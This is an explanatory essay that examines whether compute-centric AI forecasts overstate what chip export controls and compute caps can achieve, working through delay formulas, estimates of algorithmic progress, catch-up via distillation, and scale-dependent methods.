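# Do compute-centric AI forecasts overstate what controlling compute can achieve?

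## What is a compute-centric forecast, and why does it suggest that controlling compute controls AI?

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. Specialised chips supply it, and researchers measure it either by the number of chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A compute-centric forecast predicts AI progress mainly from the amount of compute developers use, adjusting for improvements in method. Several influential forecasts since 2020 take this form.

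Similar reasoning underlies export controls on advanced chips, legal duties that apply above a set amount of training compute, and proposals to ban training beyond a certain size. If capability rises with compute, whoever controls compute should be able to control capability. Critics argue that the forecasts understate the importance of data, talent and better techniques, and so exaggerate what restricting compute can achieve. Defenders reply that compute still drives the most capable systems, and that finding better techniques also takes compute.

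### Training, inference and algorithmic progress

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs data through the network and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes training as a fixed cost because the developer can copy the resulting parameters to any number of machines, whereas inference uses compute every time someone runs the model. Developers also use compute for experiments, to test ideas before committing to a large training run.

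Methods also improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives stricter filtering of training data as one example. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, the developer can use less compute, or use as much as before and get a model that would otherwise have needed three times as much. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although a good part of it may come from better data.

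The forecasts fold both things into one quantity:

$$E = C \times A$$

Here C is training compute in FLOP, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year, and E is effective compute. If one FLOP does the work of ten base-year FLOP, then A is 10, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. Because E is a product, the yearly growth factors of C and A multiply, and their logarithms add:

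$$\log g_E = \log g_C + \log g_A$$

The last ingredient is a link from E to what a model can do. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of E, so each tenfold increase in E adds about the same amount of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, checked a version of this using the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that an AI system completes half the time. They compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because compute varies a lot within a family while method hardly varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by a little under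 three. The line flattens somewhat at the top, the comparison covers only two families, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't treat the result as decisive.

### Four models, and what moves A in each

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for compute-centric forecasts in 2020 with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.) She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated the human brain as a proof of concept and worked through six hypotheses about how much compute had "trained" it. The combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. She then estimated when a developer could afford to train such a system, given trends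 in chip prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. Prices and spending give C, and algorithmic progress gives A. In her model, A rises over time regardless of research spending. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra put most of her effort into the compute requirement and relatively little into the trends, which is unfortunate for policy purposes because the size of any delay depends on the trends.

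Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, keeps Cotra's distribution for the requirement but asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, which would take eight years if E grew by half an order of magnitude a year. In his full model, A instead depends on research. Spending on research raises A with diminishing returns, and AI systems that have taken over part of the research raise it further. The median simulation went from the first milestone to the second in about three years. Davidson listed data and training environments among the model's omissions, and he assumed that developers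 would reach the second milestone by scaling up and improving existing approaches, without a new paradigm.

Epoch AI built GATE to trace what automation does to the wider economy. Its equation for algorithmic efficiency (which Epoch AI writes as S) is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

where I is investment in software research and θ sets how productive that investment is. A positive φ means that progress gets harder as A rises. So money moves A. *GATE* also gives inference a formal role: at one setting, a hundredfold increase in inference compute stands in for a tenfold increase in training compute, though only within a limited range. The institute concedes that it leaves out the availability and quality of data, and that a single number for A cannot show how a method's benefit varies with the scale of training.

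The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecast on a benchmark rather than the brain. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a fully automated programmer would require. In the model, research then drives A through coding labour, experiment compute and what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An earlier version counted only labour, and adding experiment compute moved the forecast back by about a year. Software accounts for most of the progress toward human-level AI in most of the group's simulations, even though the model is compute-centric. The group does not model data separately, in effect assuming that data improve in step with algorithms.

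Research inputs therefore change A in every model except Cotra's, but restricting compute affects A differently across the models. In Cotra's model, it has no effect on A. In GATE, it affects A through research budgets. In the AI Futures model, fewer chips mean less experiment compute, so A also grows more slowly. According to the AI Futures group, Davidson's model also includes experiment compute among its research inputs.

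### How long is the delay?

The argument for controlling compute is that a restriction lowers C or slows its growth, so E grows more slowly and a capability that requires some amount E* of effective compute arrives later.

Suppose a restriction cuts C once, by a factor k, after which C resumes its old growth from the lower base. Without the cut, E starts at E₀, multiplies by g_E each year, and reaches E* after log(E*/E₀)/log g_E years. With the cut it starts at E₀/k and needs log(kE*/E₀)/log g_E years. Subtract one from the other:

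$$\text{delay} = \frac{\log k}{\log g_E}$$

The delay does not depend on E*, so it is the same for a capability that is close and for one that is far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, taking away nine tenths of a developer's compute delays it by one year, and taking away half delays it by under four months. At the slower rate in Davidson's simple calculation, half an order of magnitude a year, the tenfold cut causes a two-year delay. Restrictions that sound drastic can cause fairly modest delays, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of k.

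A freeze works differently. If C stops growing altogether, E grows only as fast as A, and a capability that was T years away on trend now takes

$$T \times \frac{\log g_C + \log g_A}{\log g_A}$$

years. The extra wait, T × log g_C / log g_A, gets longer the further off the capability was. Both results are sensitive to the growth of A, about which Epoch AI is candidly unsure: its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table applies the two formulas across that range and adds Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5. It assumes, purely for illustration, that C would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

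| Yearly growth of A | Delay from a one-off tenfold cut in C | Wait for a capability three years away, if C freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 13 months | 9.0 years |
| 3.5× | 10 months | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 7 months | 4.8 years |
| 50× | 5 months | 4.1 years |

All of this treats A as indifferent to the restriction. Whitfill and colleagues drop that assumption. Writing X for experiment compute, they take

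$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

from which it follows that, after a transition, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If training and experiment compute keep their proportions, halving the growth of total research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A freeze on both would in the end stop it. When the authors let the number of researchers contribute as well, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45%, which is hardly a reprieve.

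Their worked example concerns money rather than law. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In their model, this delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. These figures hold only if AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute, which their model assumes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind the time-horizon data, Kwa and colleagues (2025) expected a milder slowdown, with extra investment in algorithms partly making up for limits on compute.

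### What the restriction is for

People who say that compute offers leverage over AI can have quite different aims, and the same formulas lead to a different conclusion about each one.

One aim is to slow the whole frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, slower progress leaves more time for clear warnings of danger to appear and for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The delay formulas apply directly to this aim, provided the restriction covers every developer who could take the lead.

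A government may instead want to keep one country or firm behind another, in which case the ratio between the two developers' training compute matters. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, and both use equally good methods and grow by the same factor g_E each year, the follower trails by log k / log g_E years for as long as the ratio lasts. A restriction that slows both by the same proportion does not change the ratio. A follower who copies the leader's methods, or trains on the outputs of the leader's models, can trail by less than the ratio of chips implies.

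Denying a fixed dangerous capability to everyone is the hardest of these aims, because growth in A reduces the compute needed to reach it every year. At tenfold yearly progress, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in two years, so someone with a hundredth of the chips could train it. Epoch AI argues that if methods spread easily, then soon after the leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. A restriction could therefore slow the frontier considerably and still not keep the capability from everyone.

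### Where the inference can fail

The growth rate of A may be wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a review by the forecaster Crox, who found that both Cotra and Davidson had set the yearly growth of effective compute too low. Faster growth in A shortens every delay in the table. Faster growth in C shortens the delay from a one-off cut but lengthens the delay from a freeze, because the freeze then takes away more growth. So a forecast can underestimate progress without overstating the effect of every kind of control.

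Omitting an input can also skew a forecast in either direction. If a developer short of chips can substitute better data or better researchers, the models overstate what restricting chips achieves. But if the developer needs chips to generate and filter data, the restriction leaves it with less data as well as less compute, and a model that omits data understates the effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines a bit, which suggests he sees data more as a bottleneck than as a substitute for chips.

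A forecaster must also assume whether A depends on compute. A forecaster who assumes that A rises with time regardless of compute will understate the effect of a restriction if compute for experiments is in fact the bottleneck. Some methods also yield larger gains in larger training runs, in which case A is partly a function of C and a cut in C lowers both. But a forecaster who ties A tightly to compute will overstate the effect if researchers can find improvements on small machines, or if AI systems come to supply research labour that replaces experiments.

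Finally, the restriction may have little or no effect on how much compute developers can use. The k in the formula is the actual cut, which can be much smaller than the cut on paper if developers have stockpiles, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. A cap set above what anyone plans to use has a k of 1 and causes no delay. Errors from using the cut on paper as k almost always overstate the delay.

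### What the modellers claimed

The modellers mostly made narrower claims than the policy argument requires. Cotra was estimating a date, and Davidson the length of a transition. Davidson noted that his framework cannot predict, for example, when an AI system will become skilled at deception, a milestone that would matter to a safety regulator. Epoch AI suggested that economists might use GATE to study labour regulation, taxation and subsidies. The AI Futures group warned against trusting its model completely, because only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

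Epoch AI wrote in *GATE* that "few factors rival compute" for forecasting, once compute is adjusted for software. Over the past decade, chips, research staff and money grew together, and Whitfill and colleagues note that the same investment plausibly drives both compute and labour. Forecasters can use compute to represent all three as long as they keep growing together. A regulator who restricts chips creates a developer with plenty of money and talent but too little compute. The historical trend includes few such developers, so it gives only weak evidence about how well they would cope. Advocates who infer from compute's predictive value that controlling it controls capability need separate evidence for that step.

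## How far did the forecasts underestimate algorithmic progress?

In 2020, Cotra needed a yearly growth rate for A and had little to base one on. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, which measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Hernandez and Brown trained each newer network until it passed that mark and counted the FLOP. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and used half the compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months, which means that A grew about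 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra then lowered the rate, assuming that compute requirements would halve every two to three years, or growth in A of about 1.3-fold a year. She reasoned that image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers can optimise directly, whereas nobody could directly optimise the training of a transformative system that did not exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes her as saying that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had given this parameter less thought than any other main component of the model.

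Her source, Hernandez and Brown, gave reasons to adjust in the other direction. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain over three years, a doubling every six months. They also argued that their method leaves out what may be the largest gains, those from first making a capability possible, because it can only count savings made after somebody has reached that capability. For example, DQN was an early system that learned to play video games. They guessed that scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. They concluded that the 44-fold estimate might be far too low even for image classification.

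The figure of 44 was also fairly sensitive to how the networks were trained. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the figure would have been 30. Smoothing the learning rate schedule often changed a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

### What the correction does to the delay

Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model replaced the old growth rates with trends that Epoch AI had measured since. Drawing on that review, Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but ignored the lengthening of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected. By coincidence, 3.6 is also the corrected growth rate of physical training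 compute alone. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and outcome.

The formulas for cuts and freezes show how this affects the case for controlling compute. The last two rows of the table are for a capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| | Old rates: C 2.8×, A 1.3× | Corrected rates: C 3.6×, A 3.0× |
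|---|---|---|
| Share of growth in log E that comes from compute | 80% | 54% |
| Delay from a one-off tenfold cut in C | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Pace that remains if C freezes | 20% | 46% |
| Wait for the capability, on trend | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Wait for the capability, if C freezes | 26 years | 6.3 years |

A policymaker using the old rates would expect a freeze to add a delay of about 21 years, but at the corrected rates it adds a little over three. The delay from a one-off cut shrinks less, because it depends on the total growth of E rather than on how much of that growth continues under the restriction. Correcting A alone, with C at its old rate, already reduces the delay from a tenfold cut to 1.1 years, so nearly all of the change in that delay comes from A.

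Like the earlier table of delays, these figures are based on the assumption that A is independent of C. If algorithmic progress slows when compute is short, they understate what a restriction achieves.

Crox gives a wider gap than Alexander, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Both use threefold yearly algorithmic progress for the new figure, so their new figures differ because of physical compute. Crox uses Epoch AI's headline trend of four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute, while Alexander multiplies separate trends for spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, and gets 3.6-fold. For the old figure, Crox uses the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, which roughly double training compute each year and raise efficiency by about a quarter. Moving from Crox's old figure to his new one shortens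 the delay from a tenfold cut in compute from 2.5 years to 0.9, and lowers physical compute's share of growth from about three quarters to 56%. The two accounts differ more about what the forecasters had assumed than about what happened, so the choice between them hardly matters for policy today.

These rates account for only part of the shift in the forecast dates. Alexander writes that Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers, puts human-level AI in 2030. In Crox's breakdown, the faster growth rates move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a judgement, much harder to check than a growth rate, that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If so, they were further along than Davidson had supposed, and the estimated effective compute needed for full automation falls from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³²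 FLOP.

A commenter on Alexander's article on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought that Cotra's date would still have been far too late even if she had rounded up Hernandez and Brown's rate. The arithmetic supports this, at least for the rate as published. Growth of 1.7-fold in A, combined with her assumptions about compute, gives 4.7-fold growth in E, less than half the corrected rate. To correct the forecast, she would have had to rely on the translation result, which covered three years and compared two systems.

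### Why the later estimates disagree

The threefold rate comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fits an equation relating how well a model predicts text to its number of parameters, the amount of text it trained on and its date. The equation represents better methods as a steady yearly increase in how much each parameter and each piece of text contributes to performance. These two gains multiply because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Together, they halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

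Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists this estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. A study of the cost of using openly available models, adjusted for falling hardware prices, found about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and says training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows fivefold a year. With those inputs, compute supplies between 47% and 70% of the growth in log E, and a tenfold cut in compute sets E back by between eight months and a year.

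More recent work points higher. A difficulty for anyone measuring progress over many years is that benchmarks wear out: early models score close to zero, later ones close to full marks, and neither score says much about how good the model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that

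$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(k - d)\big)$$

where k is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models that never sat the same test become comparable through others that overlap with both. From the resulting capabilities and the models' training compute, Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A more direct check gave rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

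The scale also has a weakness, because it reduces capability to a single number. Anthropic's models do better on a software-engineering benchmark than their overall score predicts and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models show the reverse. A developer that concentrates on coding can therefore look more or less efficient depending on which tests the scale includes.

Epoch AI collected the published estimates for training on general text and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Researchers mostly lack the data to narrow this range because developers seldom disclose training compute. Some studies choose a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has used to reach it. Each trend line then rests on a handful of models, and a few are implausibly steep, including one at 30,000-fold a year. Other studies, such as *Algorithmic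 progress in language models*, use a statistical model, which draws on more data but needs stronger assumptions. That paper assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who worked on that paper and is the lead author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

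Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of performance a researcher chooses to track. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because an old design can reach it with somewhat more compute. A hard target makes better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress, because the old design might need an enormous amount of compute. Alexander attributes Cotra's low rate to this effect, since matching AlexNet was an easy task and pushing the frontier is a hard one. That can't be the full explanation, because Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement at a considerably higher accuracy, 92.9%, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. The rate differed far more between image recognition and translation than between the two levels of image recognition.

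Most of these estimates also miss improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions or reasons through problems. Counting those improvements would raise the estimated rate. But developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so some of the measured gain may not carry over to other work. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, released in 2020, avoids some of these problems. The two models took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad exam-style benchmark. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates two- to fivefold progress a year.

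A threefold rate is therefore a reasonable low-to-middle estimate for A. In the later work, only Whitfill's criticism might support 1.3, and only if accepted in full.

### Catching up and leading

The highest serious estimates measure something slightly different: how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on a capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights set by judgement, falls about 60-fold, so the compute needed halves every two months. For the following year, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold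 to 200-fold.

This is catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do. It is a poor guide to how fast better methods advance the frontier, mainly because a follower has help that the leader lacks. The most valuable help is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. This can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The leader has no stronger model to learn from. A follower also knows that the target is reachable and roughly which methods reached it, and can choose training data to suit that target.

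The first model to reach a given level of capability rarely uses as little compute as possible. A developer trying to build the best model in the world uses whatever compute it has, and no one has a reason to reach the same level with less until later. The compute needed to catch up therefore falls at first partly because developers remove waste, which helps those copying the model more than those trying to surpass it.

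Some of the 16- to 60-fold range may also be an artefact of measurement. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the test questions. Later models also more often reason at length before answering. That is a real improvement in method, but it shifts some of the compute from training to inference, and the measure excludes inference compute.

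The two rates matter for different policy aims. Someone who wants to slow the most capable developers should use a frontier rate in the delay formula. No study supports a rate as high as 60-fold a year for A at the frontier, but if A did grow that fast while C grew 3.6-fold, effective compute there would grow more than 200-fold a year, and a tenfold cut in compute would delay the leader by only five months. Someone who wants to keep a particular capability out of reach needs the catch-up rate, which determines how quickly a fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective. Cotra's and Davidson's low figure for A made slowing the leading developers look easier than it is, and if the catch-up estimates are right, it would be even more misleading about keeping a capability out of reach.

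Hernandez and Brown's argument about first-time capabilities complicates the ranking. Reaching AlexNet's 2012 performance by scaling up the methods of 2011 might have taken vastly more compute. By that standard, a breakthrough at the frontier could save more compute than years of later work on reaching the same performance more efficiently. But nobody scales up the old methods to find out, so measured trends leave out this gain.

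### Would a new paradigm show up in the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Cotra's whole approach to algorithms was mistaken. His 2021 imagined dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Only the first is easy to graph. It also argues that different methods use compute so differently that the brain's compute use is a poor guide to an AI system's, just as the brain's 20 watts of power can't be used to predict when computers will match the brain.

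In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that the model already accounts for algorithmic progress, because it assumes compute requirements halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky applies that rate to the past. It implies that developers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute and only the methods that existed before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also implies that the techniques of 2006 could have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He doesn't find this believable. In 2006 researchers could not train networks with many layers, and adding compute to shallow ones did not help much. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody had a standard way to use that much compute to make one better model.

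The objection applies directly to the formula E = C × A, because a finite A assumes that an old method would match a new one given enough extra compute. If the old method stops improving at some point, no amount is enough, and the ratio has no meaning. Hernandez and Brown had noticed the same problem and warned that some comparisons "would just yield an astronomical number". There is now some experimental support for Yudkowsky's first example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older networks grows with the amount of compute.

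Alexander answers that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by 2026. He argues that capability has kept rising predictably with effective compute, with only two changes in the trend. The first came around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster, and Cotra's forecast took it into account. The second came around 2024, when developers began to let models use more compute on each answer, and the length of tasks that AI systems could complete started to grow faster. He does not think this amounts to a new paradigm. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and Alexander thinks the first happened.

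This is a good answer for the six years it covers, but Yudkowsky was mostly talking about three decades. He allowed that AI arriving as early as 2025 might use methods much like those of 2021, and he tentatively put the next large shift at around 2040. So both of them would have expected no new paradigm by 2026. Yudkowsky also argued that even a modest change within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than half in two years. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, has easily exceeded that threshold, since it cuts the compute needed ninefold in two years.

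The reply also doesn't settle whether a new paradigm would make controlling compute more or less effective. A method that needed far less compute would undercut restrictions on chips, perhaps suddenly, and no one could have predicted it from trends fitted to language models since 2012. But the last paradigm change, to deep learning, had the opposite effect. Yudkowsky points out that before deep learning, developers had little use for enormous training runs. Deep learning worked only with far more compute than the older methods could use, which made chips worth controlling.

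## Does algorithmic progress itself depend on compute?

The delay tables so far treat algorithmic efficiency (A) as independent of training compute (C). There are two reasons to doubt this. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a developer with fewer chips can run fewer tests and may find fewer improvements. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so a developer limited to small runs benefits less from them.

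Both effects fit into one formula:

$$A = B \times C^{s}$$

B is the part of algorithmic efficiency that would have grown anyway, and s measures how strongly A follows compute. Effective compute is then B × C^(1+s), and a one-off cut in C by a factor k sets a developer back by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{(1+s)\log k}{\log g_E}$$

When s is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. At the other extreme, B is constant and all growth in A comes from growth in C. The delay is then log k / log g_C, and freezing C stops all progress. The table compares both extremes and the midpoint, using the corrected growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for C and 3.0-fold for A. The last row is again for a capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which would take 2.9 years at these growth rates.

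| Share of growth in log A that comes from compute | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from a one-off tenfold cut in C | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Pace that remains if C freezes | 46% | 23% | 0% |
| Wait for the capability, if C freezes | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | Forever |

Dividing past growth between C and A attributes 54% to compute and 46% to algorithms in all three columns. A forecaster who concludes that growth would continue at 46% of its past pace after a freeze has assumed the first column, and understates the effect of the freeze if either of the others is closer to the truth.

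The scale effect is immediate, as the formula implies. Losing compute for experiments has a delayed effect, because a developer that loses chips keeps the methods it already has and falls behind only as it fails to find new ones.

### Methods that are worth more in larger runs

The main evidence for the scale effect is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the sources of the progress measured in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That earlier paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in predicting text fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

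They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to perform as well. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, each component reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. The gains also overlapped. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, the standard network for text before transformers, but would have been 21.7 times as efficient if the individual gains had multiplied. The researchers compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part has improved.

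Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text and other changes that the researchers couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

So they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

$$L = 1.9 + K\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and K is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improve faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs more compute than a transformer by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The advantage was 7.9-fold at one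 level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level. An LSTM needs roughly a hundred times as much compute to reach the lower level as the higher one. A transformer stripped of four later refinements scaled almost exactly like a modern one, which suggests that those refinements help about the same amount at any size.

Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets puts the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. The advantage reaches 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

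The second scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between the size of the network and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, which is now called the Chinchilla rule after their model. The old rule wastes a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that by 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency, but they don't know how many developers had followed the old rule.

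The two scale-dependent changes, together with a 2.6-fold gain from everything that works equally well at any scale, produce a reconstructed gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of that gain and about 72% of the full 22,000-fold gain, which includes a factor of 6.5 that remains unexplained.

Small models benefited much less from algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would have delivered.

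The result also means that A depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same design every year with more compute and no new ideas. Its algorithmic efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer trained with the same compute. A smooth historical trend in A may therefore largely reflect one old discovery becoming more valuable as training runs grow.

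### From 29 million parameters to the frontier

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 352-fold figure applies to a run about 65,000 times larger, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a very large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that anchor, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They report that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every variant. But with uncertainty this wide, the reconstruction gains little credibility from coming within a factor of seven of the estimate it was meant to explain.

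The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two because Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam, until Srećković and colleagues nearly closed the gap in 2025 by choosing the right settings. Other evidence on whether architecture affects scaling is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but Hestness and colleagues found that exponents hardly change from one design to another, as did Bansal and colleagues.

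A more direct test would measure how much capability has risen at each of several very different training budgets. Ho and colleagues describe this test but leave it for future work. Their own estimate of algorithmic progress assumes the same gain at every budget.

A calculation in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, based on an earlier version of the MIT results, gives a rough idea of which column of the table applies. Algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These figures imply doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, so about half of the growth in log A came from growth in compute. However, nearly all of the 155-fold improvement comes from the switch to transformers, and without it progress at constant compute is very slow.

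Forethought suspects that the MIT estimate understates how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. One later paper puts the gain at sevenfold for 10²² FLOP, and another puts it at twentyfold for 10²⁰. These estimates are inconsistent, but in both papers the gain grows with scale. At least one other method becomes less useful with scale. Filtering the training data helps small runs but, according to one paper that Forethought discusses, stops helping when compute is plentiful enough.

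All of this concerns how well models predict text, but much of the recent improvement in their abilities has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model tries each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen, so Forethought expects the method to work poorly below a certain scale. Nobody has yet measured how the method's benefit varies with compute.

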